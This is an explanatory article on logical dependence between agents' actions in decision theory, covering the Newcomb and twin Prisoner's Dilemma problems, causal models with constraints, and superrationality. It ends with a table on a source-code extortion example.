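# Logical dependence between agents' actions

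## What does it mean for two actions to be logically linked?

In decision theory, two actions are logically linked when they are related by logic or mathematics even though neither causes the other. A simple example uses calculators instead of agents. Two calculators of different designs are on opposite sides of the world, and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each. A person who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. No signal passes between the calculators, and breaking one would not affect the other. The displays match because both calculators compute the same sum, which has only one answer.

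In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, to distinguish logical dependence from causal dependence and coincidence. Suppose a scribe in Paris copies down whatever the calculator there displays. Her note depends causally on the display, because she would have written a different number if the display had shown one. Now suppose both calculators happen to be pink. Their colors match, but neither depends on the other. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

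Yudkowsky and Soares's term "subjunctive dependence" covers both the scribe's note and the matching displays, but not the pink casings. It is wider than logical dependence because it includes ordinary causation as a special case. Levinstein and Soares (2020) rely on the same notion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where they treat several implementations of one mathematical function as having identical results, even in counterfactual scenarios.

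The calculators would agree even if they had no shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine them on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. This example answers a sceptic who attributes the agreement to a common cause, the history of mathematics and engineering behind both machines. The sceptic's explanation has trouble even on Earth, because each display is fully caused by its own keystrokes and circuits, and arithmetic is the reason two different circuit designs produce the same number.

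The example depends on the difference between a function and the physical process that computes it. A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input. Addition takes 6288 and 1048 to 7336, and did so before anyone built a calculator. A process happens somewhere, takes time and can go wrong. If a cosmic ray strikes the Tokyo machine and its display shows 7337, the machine has failed to compute the sum, which is still 7336. The two displays are therefore only as strongly linked as the machines are reliable. Talking about functions in this way need not commit anyone to a realm of abstract objects. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they posit such things to simplify the exposition and stay agnostic about their metaphysical status.

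Like a calculator, an agent carries out a function. An agent's function maps situations to choices and is called its decision algorithm, whether or not anyone has written it down. A twin is another agent that runs the same decision algorithm on the same input, so twins' actions match for the same reason that the calculators' displays match. Twins need not be made of the same material. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher Lewis (1979) wrote that a replica of him could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus.

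A predictor is anything whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the agent's choice. Its behaviour can be linked to that choice in the same way as a twin's. The predictor may model the agent, in its head, on paper or in software, and see what the model does. If the agent is deterministic and the model is perfect, the forecast always matches the choice. Flaws in the model weaken the link but don't remove it.

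Sometimes the forecast concerns an agent's policy rather than a single action. An action is what the agent does on one occasion, while a policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation the agent might make. A driver who may meet a red or a green light, and who can stop or go at either, has two possible actions but four possible policies. Someone who forecasts what she would do at a red light is forecasting part of her policy, even if the light turns out to be green.

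### Variables, graphs and interventions

Decision theorists describe such cases with variables. A variable stands for a question with several possible answers, such as what number the Paris display shows. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. In the graph for the calculators, an arrow runs from the Paris display to the scribe's note, but none runs between Paris and Tokyo.

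An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while cutting it off from whatever normally determines it. The usual notation, do(X = x), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To intervene on X in a graph, one deletes the arrows into X, sets X to x, and recomputes every variable downstream. The other variables keep their original probabilities.

Observing a value can support different conclusions from setting it. Suppose someone has not worked out the sum and thinks 7336 and 7326 are equally likely. If she reads 7336 on the Paris display, she becomes nearly certain that Tokyo shows 7336 too. If she instead pastes a sticker marked 7336 over the Paris display, she learns nothing about Tokyo, although the scribe will copy the sticker. In symbols, P(Tokyo = 7336 | Paris = 7336) is close to 1, while P(Tokyo = 7336 | do(Paris = 7336)) stays at one half.

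The two established theories of rational choice disagree about which of these probabilities an agent should use when the variable is her own action. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the action a for which this quantity is highest:

E[U | A = a] = Σ P(o | A = a) · U(o)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the same rule with an intervention in place of an observation:

E[U | do(A = a)] = Σ P(o | do(A = a)) · U(o)

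A is the variable for the agent's action, and a is one of the actions open to her. Each o is a possible outcome, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how much she wants it. P is the probability she assigns based on her own beliefs, and the bar means "given". Σ adds up the products of probability and utility over all outcomes, which gives the expected utility E, the average utility weighted by probability. P(o | A = a) is a conditional probability, the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a, so it is defined only if the agent assigns a nonzero probability to a. Anything she has already observed also goes after the bar in both formulas.

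An evidential decision theorist picks the action that would be the best news, and a causal decision theorist picks the action whose effects are best in expectation. Each formula also specifies how to construct a hypothetical, the picture of the world an agent uses to judge one of her options. In EDT, the agent constructs it by conditioning on the action, and in CDT, by intervening on it.

The formulas usually lead to the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who argues that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat the result as settled. Studying causes his chance of passing to rise, so he is more likely to pass both given that he studies and given an intervention that makes him study. The formulas can lead to different choices only when an action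 correlates with something it does not cause.

Some versions of CDT don't use graphs. Robert Stalnaker, and after him Allan Gibbard and William Harper, used the probability that an outcome would follow if the agent acted in a certain way. Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's present acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, so the graph version can represent the others here.

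### The twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem

Two cases dominate the literature on actions that correlate without causing each other. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a simple version of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. Two identical deterministic agents each choose once between cooperating and defecting. They cannot communicate, and both know they are identical. The table lists the agent's utility first and the twin's second.

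| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In either column the agent gets one unit more by defecting, so decision theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. But both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and by stipulation they will act alike.

Newcomb's problem replaces the twin with a predictor. An agent faces a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take B alone or take both. A reliable predictor (correct 99 per cent of the time in Yudkowsky and Soares's version) has forecast her choice and put the million in B if and only if the forecast was that she would take B alone. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

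| | Forecast: B alone | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes B alone** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates taking B alone, because it yields exactly $1,000 more whatever B contains. Yet B will very probably be full for someone who takes it alone and very probably be empty for someone who takes both.

### Where the idea came from

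The physicist William Newcomb devised the box problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 as a conflict between two principles of choice, dominance and maximising expected utility. Nozick's paper also contained a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Several writers in the next decade remarked that the two puzzles were related, and Lewis argued in 1979 that they are the same puzzle.

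His argument removes the inessential features of Newcomb's problem one at a time. The forecast does not have to come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it, which everyone agrees is essential. No one even has to make a forecast, as long as some process that could have served as the basis for one determines whether the million arrives. The best such process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of her predicament to see what it does. The most readily available replica is usually another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner. With suitable payoffs, "I get my million if and only if the predictor forecasts that I will decline the thousand" then becomes "I get my million if and only if you decline your thousand", which is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

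Lewis also worked out how good the replica has to be before the two ways of reckoning part company. Let p be the agent's confidence that the process will match her choice if she takes the thousand, and q her confidence that it will match if she declines. Count the million as one unit and the thousand as r, which is 0.001 if value goes with money. By conditional expectation, declining is worth q. Taking the thousand is worth r plus the chance of a mismatch, 1 − p. Declining therefore comes out ahead when p + q is greater than 1 + r, or in other words when the average of p and q exceeds (1 + r)/2. That is 0.5005, hardly better than a coin toss. The figure matters because it takes the subject out of science fiction: two ordinary people who think somewhat alike can clear it. (Lewis himself would have taken the thousand in either puzzle, however good the replica, on the ground that he would get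 his million or not regardless.)

Lewis's calculation represents the tie between agent and replica only as a degree of confidence. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thought the tie involved more than that. He imagined walking up to what seems to be a huge mirror and feeling flesh where the glass should be. The universe he imagined is symmetrical and fully deterministic, and the figure opposite is his double. When he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. He does not cause the second throw, since the double's own arm does that, but he can ensure it. Leslie insisted that ensuring the second throw differs from gaining evidence about it.

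He called the relation "quasi-causing". Unlike causation, it runs in both directions. A present choice can also quasi-cause a past one, as when a computer model of him has already made the choice he is now making. The relation comes in degrees, because a crude replica matches him less often than a good one. In his story, the two throws are linked because the two halves of the universe mirror each other and obey the same deterministic laws, so it follows mathematically that their histories keep matching.

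Soares and Fallenstein's central complaint about CDT is that it neglects "non-causal logical constraints". In the twin dilemma, they wrote, the two actions have a logical connection but no causal one. A logical constraint excludes some combinations of values, in the way that a proposition and its negation cannot both be true. Their text first appeared in 2014 as a technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) is a paper on the same subject for a conference on artificial general intelligence, and MIRI's *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* (2015) describes it as a compressed version of some of the earlier material.

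By their account, constraints of this kind arise easily wherever others know something about an agent's decision procedure and act on what they expect it to do, even if they are not perfect copies of the agent. In one of their examples, an artificial agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can forecast its choice with 90 per cent accuracy. That accuracy excludes no combination of choice and forecast, so "constraint" fits this case more loosely than it fits the twins. How loosely it fits depends on where the accuracy comes from. Programmers who read the code and work out what it will do are like the second calculator, except that their errors come from occasional misreadings rather than a cosmic ray. If they know only that nine in ten agents of this make defect, it is much less clear that their forecast depends on this agent's algorithm at all.

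## Why can it be inconsistent to set linked variables separately?

The simplest logical constraint holds between a proposition and its negation. Let X be 1 if "It is raining in Paris" is true and 0 if it is false, and define Y the same way for "It is not raining in Paris". Then Y = 1 − X. Only two of the four combinations of values are logically possible, because X and Y cannot both be 1 or both be 0.

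A standard causal model cannot exclude inconsistent combinations of values. In the usual definition, restated in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a model consists of variables and structural equations. Each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of others, and an intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant. Any equation can be replaced, so one can intervene on any set of variables at once and choose the constants freely. Suppose X = 1 means that it is raining in Paris and Y = 1 means that it is not. Replacing X's equation with X = 1 and Y's with Y = 1 produces a model that still has a solution, in which it is both raining and not raining in Paris.

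Drawing an arrow from X to Y and giving Y the equation Y = 1 − X prevents the contradiction only if one intervenes on X alone. For example, do(X = 1) makes Y 0. But do(Y = 1) deletes that equation, which is the only connection between the two variables in the model, so X keeps the value it had. If it was raining, this single intervention leaves X and Y both 1. Reversing the arrow causes the same problem for interventions on X. Arrows in both directions give the right result when one intervenes on either variable alone, but intervening on both deletes both equations and makes the contradiction possible again.

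Arrows can't represent this link because they stand for connections that an intervention can break, and no intervention on a proposition's negation can break its connection with the proposition. In this case one could leave Y out of the model without losing anything, but in other cases people measure and act on all the linked variables and want to keep them.

### Adding constraints to a causal model

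The main example in *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) is cholesterol. Low-density lipoprotein cholesterol (LDL) contributes to the build-up of plaque in the arteries, while high-density lipoprotein cholesterol (HDL) helps to prevent it. Doctors also report total cholesterol (TOT), which equals LDL + HDL if those are its only parts. A standard causal model still allows LDL to be set to 120 mg/dL, HDL to 70 and TOT to 180, although 120 and 70 make 190. No drug or diet could produce this combination. Dropping TOT from the model would remove the problem, but doctors need TOT and the other parts to estimate LDL, which is hard to measure directly.

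Cholesterol is a case of a whole and its parts, but Beckers and colleagues list other relations that cause the same problem. A model may contain a person's weight in both pounds and kilograms, or a point's Cartesian and polar coordinates. It may describe a gas both by the velocities of its molecules and by its temperature and pressure. A constraint also doesn't have to be an equation. It may require only that X not exceed Y, or that X and Y have the same sign. Fixing one variable then limits the values the other can take without determining its exact value.

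Their remedy is to add the constraints as a separate component. A causal model with constraints is a triple (S, F, C):

- S, the signature, lists the variables and their possible values. It separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous ones.
- F is a set of structural equations. Some endogenous variables may have none.
- C is the set of permitted assignments, each of which gives a value to every variable in the model.

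If C contains every possible assignment and every endogenous variable has an equation, the result is an ordinary causal model.

An intervention still replaces equations with constants, but it leaves C untouched. Let u be a context, meaning an assignment of values to the exogenous variables, and let Y ← y be the intervention that sets Y to y. A solution is then an assignment that agrees with u, satisfies the equations as they stand after the intervention, and belongs to C. For a model M and a claim φ about the endogenous variables:

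(M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y]φ if and only if φ is true in every solution.

The left-hand side reads "in M and u, φ would hold if Y were set to y". Sometimes there is no solution when Y is set to y. Every claim of this form is then true, because there is no solution in which φ is false. "If Y were set to y, the patient would recover" and "if Y were set to y, the patient would die" are both true, so neither helps someone decide whether to set Y to y. The form ⟨Y ← y⟩φ avoids this problem because it holds only if φ is true in at least one solution.

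The new operation is disconnection. Applying disc(X) deletes the equation for X and puts nothing in its place, so X can take any value that the constraints and the remaining equations allow. Formally:

(M, u) ⊨ [disc(X), Y ← y]φ if and only if (M₋X, u) ⊨ [Y ← y]φ,

where M₋X is M without the equation for X. Beckers and colleagues prove that this amounts to trying every value of X in turn. A claim holds after one disconnects X and sets Y exactly when it holds after Y ← y combined with X ← x, for each possible x. Any combined setting that violates a constraint has no solution and so makes no difference to the result. Only the values of X that fit the new value of Y count.

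One of their examples shows the whole procedure. Two researchers study heatstroke, one recording temperature in Celsius (TC) and the other in Fahrenheit (TF). The combined model has an exogenous variable U, two equations and a constraint:

- TC = U
- HS = 1 if TC ≥ 40, and HS = 0 otherwise, where HS = 1 means that the patient has heatstroke
- Constraint: TF = 1.8 × TC + 32

TF has no equation of its own. In the context U = 35, TC is 35, TF is 1.8 × 35 + 32 = 95, and HS is 0.

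Suppose someone sets TC to 40. The constant replaces the equation TC = U, the constraint gives TF = 104, and HS becomes 1. If they instead set TF to 104, which is the same temperature, the equation TC = U is still in force, so TC must be 35. But the constraint requires TC to be 40 when TF is 104, so there is no solution. Disconnecting TC removes the equation TC = U. The constraint then gives TC = (104 − 32) / 1.8 = 40, and HS is 1, as it should be.

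The rain example works the same way. Let X take its value from the context, and let C contain only assignments in which X + Y = 1. If we disconnect X and set Y to 1, X becomes 0. There is no solution if we set both to 1.

### Choosing what gives way

In the temperature example, only one variable can change to keep the values consistent, whereas in the cholesterol example LDL, HDL or both could change. Suppose a patient's diet makes LDL 120 and HDL 70, and an intervention then sets TOT to 180.

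| Equations disconnected | LDL | HDL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 70 | No solution, since the parts add up to 190 |
| LDL only | 110 | 70 | One solution |
| HDL only | 120 | 60 | One solution |
| Both | Any value | 180 minus LDL | Many solutions |

Lowering the patient's total cholesterol by ten helps her arteries if the drop comes from LDL, the harmful kind, but hurts them if it comes from HDL, the useful kind. Beckers and colleagues, who reach the same results symbolically in a fuller model with a third kind of cholesterol, call the intervention ambiguous when both LDL and HDL are free to change. They take the term from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Many possible worlds fit "lower total cholesterol by ten", so the intervention isn't contradictory, but it doesn't specify which of them results.

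The polar coordinates make the choice easier to picture. A point at (3, 4) is 5 units from the origin. To make its horizontal coordinate 4, someone could slide it sideways to (4, 4), push it outwards along the line from the origin to about (4, 5.33), or swing it round the origin to (4, 3). Each movement corresponds to disconnecting a different pair of variables. If the target is 6, swinging the point cannot work, because its horizontal coordinate cannot exceed its distance from the origin, which stays at 5. The geometry is the same for all three movements, so it doesn't determine which of them "set the horizontal coordinate to 4" means, and whoever asks the question has to say what stays fixed.

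An intervention may also be undefined, which is different from being inconsistent or ambiguous. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) explains that in the statistician Philip Dawid's framework, the modeller states which interventions are allowed. One of the paper's examples includes interventions on one variable but not on two others, so a question about setting either of those two has no answer in that model. After an inconsistent intervention in a model with constraints, by contrast, every answer is vacuously true.

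### Constraints that interventions can switch off

Blom and Mooij (2018), in *Causal Constraints Models*, arrived at a similar idea by studying systems that settle into equilibrium over time. They proved that structural equations cannot fully describe the equilibria of even a basic enzyme reaction, because the equations leave out how the equilibrium depends on the starting concentrations. In their models, each constraint comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. For example, "supply equals demand" holds without any intervention and under interventions on supply, demand or both, but not when someone fixes the price.

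Such lists precisely distinguish a causal equation from a logical constraint. An ordinary structural equation for Y holds except when someone intervenes on Y, while a functional law, as Blom and Mooij call it, holds under every intervention. Their example is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of N particles, with k a constant. If the volume is fixed, a standard model needs one equation that gives P from T and another that gives T from P. These arrows in both directions fail as they did for the rain, because one can set pressure and temperature together to values that violate the law. In a causal constraints model, setting both variables has a solution only if the chosen values obey the law.

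However, these models can have no solution even when an intervention involves no contradiction. Blom and Mooij also describe a model of predators and prey, such as wolves and deer. If someone holds the number of wolves too low, the model has no solution, because the deer keep multiplying and never reach an equilibrium. A gamekeeper could still keep the number of wolves that low. Making a proposition and its negation both true is impossible in a stronger sense, because no state, stable or unstable, would count as doing so.

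Beckers and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. They compare their own with a later version of Blom and Mooij's paper, written with Bongers, and acknowledge that its constraints are more general because some interventions can switch them off. But that framework has no counterpart to disconnection, which lets a modeller specify that LDL, and not HDL, should change when the total does.

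### Which real actions count as interventions?

So far the interventions have been operations on a model. We also need to decide whether a real action counts as setting only one variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how easily the answer becomes circular. In their imagined conversation, Sofia believes that one measured quantity causes another. She predicts that if Omar sets the effect to 5, the cause will keep its usual spread of values. Omar does something that makes the effect 5, but the cause is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on the cause as well. No evidence can then count against her theory, because she accepts an action as an intervention on the effect alone only if the cause behaves as she predicted.

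The natural reading of "intervention" has the same fault. On that reading, an action counts as a given intervention if it gives the targeted variables the right distribution, leaves the mechanisms behind the other variables alone and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that every causal model that fits the passive observations then trivially passes all interventional tests. They also set out four requirements that each look harmless, including that an action that behaves exactly like an intervention should count as that intervention, and that no action should count as two interventions with different predicted results. Any reading that meets all four is this same circular reading.

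On a reading that drops one of the requirements, evidence can count against a model. Total cholesterol is again the example. In an artificial population, LDL and HDL vary independently around zero, and a patient's heart disease score averages 2 × LDL − HDL. Someone who records only the total of LDL and HDL will find that the score rises by half a unit on average for each extra unit of the total. An action that raises LDL by one unit also raises the total by one, but it raises the score by two. Raising HDL by one unit lowers the score by one. The score rises by the predicted half unit only if the increase in the total is split evenly between LDL and HDL. Jørgensen and colleagues show that, on one non-circular reading and for the interventions they consider, no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease is valid, whichever way the arrow points.

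Requiring an action to change one thing and hold everything else fixed doesn't help. A person who takes up smoking for a week will also take smoking breaks and carry a lighter. Jørgensen and colleagues quote Lewis's example of kangaroos without tails. If their tracks in the sand stayed as they are, something quite different would have to be producing them. One response is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, but Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which the same model passes under one measure of simplicity and fails under another.

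### The twins' actions as a constraint

The methods in these papers also apply to the twin dilemma, though none of the papers discusses twins. Let A be the agent's action and O her twin's, each either "cooperate" or "defect". Twins act alike, so A = O, and the only permitted assignments are those in which both cooperate or both defect.

Suppose the algorithm shared by the agent and her twin in fact outputs "cooperate". In a model without constraints, setting the agent's action A to "defect" leaves the twin's action O at "cooperate", so the agent gets 3 and her twin gets 0. Causal decision theory relies on this outcome when it favours defection, but the outcome requires identical machines, working properly on the same input, to do different things. Once the model includes the constraint A = O, it has no solution if A is set to "defect" and O's equation is kept, because that equation still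 sets O to "cooperate".

The kind of inconsistency depends on what A stands for. If A is the movement of the agent's hand, someone could seize the hand and make it defect. A and O would then differ without logical contradiction, although the case as described rules out such interference. If A is what the shared algorithm outputs on this input, A and O are the same quantity under two names, so giving them different values is a contradiction. A causal decision theorist may prefer to treat the choice as an event in one body. But the agent is asking what to decide, not what would happen if someone seized her hand, and she decides by running the algorithm.

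Beckers and colleagues suggest that one could relax constraints to allow assignments close enough to a permitted one. That might work for a slightly inaccurate thermometer, but not for a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, because an agent who can only cooperate or defect has no action close to cooperation. Modelling an unreliable predictor requires probabilities instead.

For exact twins, a model can restore consistency by allowing only interventions that give A and O the same value. Alternatively, it can let both variables change by disconnecting O whenever one sets A, so that setting A to "defect" makes O "defect" too. Functional decision theorists get a similar effect from a graph in which both actions depend on a node for the algorithm. Under either repair, the agent compares mutual cooperation, worth 2 to her, with mutual defection, worth 1.

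The constraint A = O is symmetrical, so it does not itself require O to change. One could just as well keep O at "cooperate" and conclude that the agent cannot defect, which would leave her with only one option. Disconnecting O assumes that her twin's action varies with her choice. A causal decision theorist will reject that assumption, arguing that nothing the agent does affects her twin.

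## How does an agent's policy become tied to other parts of the world?

Whether a twin's action should vary with the agent's own depends on why the two match. The simplest reason is that one is a copy of the other. Actions can also match because someone models the agent or reads her program, or because strangers reason their way to the same conclusion.

### Copies

Copies of an agent share a decision algorithm, and in the same situation they also share its input. Levinstein and Soares argue that an agent who controls the output of her algorithm also controls the output of her twin's, because the two are the same algorithm. This holds only while their inputs match. If one copy wakes in a red room and the other in a blue one, and the algorithm takes account of colour, they can act differently even if both run it without error. Copies also become less alike as each gathers its own memories.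 If they decide by tossing coins, they have the same probability of choosing each action but may still act differently.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) calls the decisions of identical agents "linked" and uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show the link's effect. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She doesn't know which day it is when she wakes. Each time, she can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

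Suppose all her winnings go to some cause, which is the only thing she cares about. Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty cannot tell their situations apart, so either both buy or both decline. Buying loses x after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails:

½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

If Sleeping Beauty cares about the total winnings of the Beauties who wake, she should buy at any price below £2/3, whereas a single bet on the same coin would be worth making only below 50p. If she cares about their average winnings, tails brings her only 1 − x, where x is the price in pounds, and the limit falls back to 50p. The value of each joint decision therefore depends on her preferences, while the link determines which joint decisions can happen. Copies can even have opposed preferences, because two copies who each want everything for themselves disagree about who should get it.

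Armstrong lets Beauty work out the price on Sunday and commit her later selves to it, which a causal decision theorist can accept. Some of his other cases rely on linked decisions without any earlier commitment. He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object in those cases that the idea of linked decisions seems to build in evidential decision theory.

### Forecasts from a model

A predictor can be tied to an agent without running her algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor with an accurate mental picture of the agent's decision function in effect has her twin in mind. The predictor and the agent share whatever part of her reasoning the picture reproduces, which may be quite coarse. Someone who knows that a friend always buys the cheapest ticket can forecast her purchase without knowing anything about her neurons. The forecast fails if the picture omits a consideration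 that would have changed her mind, if she has changed since the predictor studied her, or if she decides by tossing a coin after the predictor has left.

A predictor can make accurate forecasts without modelling the agent's reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, so a predictor could beat chance by checking passports. The predictor could also paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like these. The passport forecast is correlated with the agent's choice but not logically linked to it, because her passport and the forecast would have been the same even if her reasoning had led her to the other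 choice.

### Readers of source code

An artificial agent may face a more thorough predictor, because someone else can have its program and either run it or analyse it to find out what the agent will do. In the simplest example, the predictor is itself a program. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) describes a contest, devised by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which each program receives its opponent's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own will cooperate with a copy of itself.

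This program compares texts, so renaming one variable in the opponent would end the cooperation, even though the opponent would still compute the same function. Other programs avoid the problem by searching for a proof that the opponent cooperates. A human reader has similar trouble. Soares and Fallenstein ask how anyone would recognise an algorithm written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. A reader may also lack data that the program will use, or the time to work through the program.

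An out-of-date copy of an agent's code need not weaken the link between the agent and whoever reads the code by much. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has an agent's original source code, but the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher acts. The researcher then has to predict whether the agent will rewrite itself and how the new version will behave. The decision to rewrite is also an output of the original code, so a good enough reader can still predict what the agent will do after the change.

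### Independent reasoners

Agents who have never heard of each other can be tied together by answering the same question. Altair imagines Mayan engineers who build a multiplying machine from cords and pegs while Chinese cartographers automate the abacus. Each group enters 758,439 × 990,452 into its machine. An onlooker who hasn't worked out the product thinks the third digit is as likely to be odd as even. She then inspects the machines and finds that both multiply correctly, so their third digits must match.

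In an ordinary causal graph, her knowledge of the two mechanisms screens off any common cause in their histories. Each output then depends only on its own machine, so the graph gives a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼ that both third digits are odd. The right answer is ½, because the digits are either both odd or both even. The graph lacks a variable for the product itself, which she is still uncertain about.

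In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) proposed that decisions can match for the same reason that a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. If the Prisoner's Dilemma also has one rational answer, every ideally rational player will find it, so all will cooperate or all will defect. Each does better if all cooperate than if all defect, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they are rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on the others to rely on that, and so on.

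The argument doesn't require one player's decision to change everyone else's, though it can sound that way. Hofstadter illustrated this with a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the same division problem. Someone who checks her work and corrects her own answer from 49 to 39 now expects the envelopes to contain 39, but she doesn't think the numbers inside have changed.

Douglas Hofstadter tried the prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends and published the results in *Scientific American* in 1983. He wrote to them that they were all about equally bright and forbade them to consult anyone. Each friend made a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which applied against each of the nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing, and two defectors earned $1 each. When a defector was paired with a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing.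 If all had cooperated, each would have received $57, and if all had defected, $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Even the cooperators mostly didn't have the reasons Hofstadter had hoped for. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The trial was a single round among people he had picked himself, and he later wished that the letter had stressed pure reasoning more. Still, the results give little support to the idea that clever people will reason their way to cooperation when nobody has suggested the argument to them.

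The most instructive player was Scott Buresh. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed the others were like him, and so expected six or seven cooperators, which was very accurate. He then worked out that defecting pays more however many others cooperate, and defected. He had used his own mind as a model of the others', but he didn't account for them making this last calculation too. If they had all reasoned as he did, nobody would have cooperated.

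A player can earn more by cooperating even if her choice is tied to only some of the nineteen others. Suppose that k of the twenty, including her, are certain to choose alike, and that the rest will defect regardless. If the k players cooperate, each of them earns 3(k − 1) dollars. If they defect, everyone defects and each earns $19. Cooperating is better once k reaches 8, when each of the k players earns $21. The group has to be larger if some of the outsiders cooperate regardless, because the group then gains more by defecting. With six such outsiders, the group needs ten members.

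Players can also share a rule for acting at random. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, each of twenty people may claim a billion dollars, but a person who claims it gets it only if no one else does. If they all follow the same deterministic rule, either all twenty claim or none do, so no one gets the money. If each rolls a twenty-sided die and claims only on one particular face, exactly one person claims about 38 per cent of the time, which gives each player nearly a 2 per cent chance of the billion.

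But similarity can make matters worse. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game in which each of twenty people sits in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. If a player thinks each of the others will refrain with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, then refraining is worth $1,000 × 0.9¹⁹, or about $135. At 0.85 it is worth about $46, so she should push. A player who feels a slight temptation to push has reason to think the others feel it too, which gives all of them more reason to push. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt".

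Hofstadter's argument for cooperation is also incomplete. A causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players will reach the same answer but hold that the answer is to defect. To conclude that players should cooperate, Hofstadter compares a world in which cooperation is rational with one in which defection is rational. At most one of these worlds is possible, so the comparison requires an account of how to reason about impossible worlds.

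Armstrong accepts superrationality for agents who know they are identical but thinks it fails otherwise. For agents who differ, he defines a "linking" as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, because two players who believe it will both cooperate. "We will choose differently" is not self-confirming, because a player who believes it expects her opponent to cooperate if she defects, so both players defect and therefore choose alike.

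Armstrong's agents look for self-confirming linkings and adopt them with anyone who would do the same. In one example, two Beauties may differ slightly because each has an even chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than it pays. They can still safely assume that they will make the same decision at any price below about 67p or above about 72p. But the belief that the other player will choose as if the decisions were independent can also be self-confirming, and Armstrong says that causal decision theory can be seen as adopting it. An agent therefore needs more than self-confirmation to decide which linking to accept. Armstrong doesn't consider linkings that are merely likely.

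### What the agent would do

Someone who copies, models or reads an agent usually captures more than one of its actions. An agent's program has a response to every input it might receive, and someone reading the program can examine any of these responses, including those to inputs that never arrive. This is why other parts of the world are so often tied to the agent's policy rather than to a single action.

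In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the payment but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. The driver's decision therefore depends on how she would act in the city. If she would refuse to pay, the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

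Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts a million dollars in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full nearly always finds B empty, because the predictor has forecast that choice.

Soares and Fallenstein give a harsher example. A researcher with an agent's source code can release a computer virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million within a day. She releases it only if she is quite sure that the agent would pay. Suppose she can predict perfectly whether it would.

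| Agent's policy | What the researcher does | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the virus appears | Releases it | $100 million |
| Refuse if the virus appears | Keeps it | Nothing |

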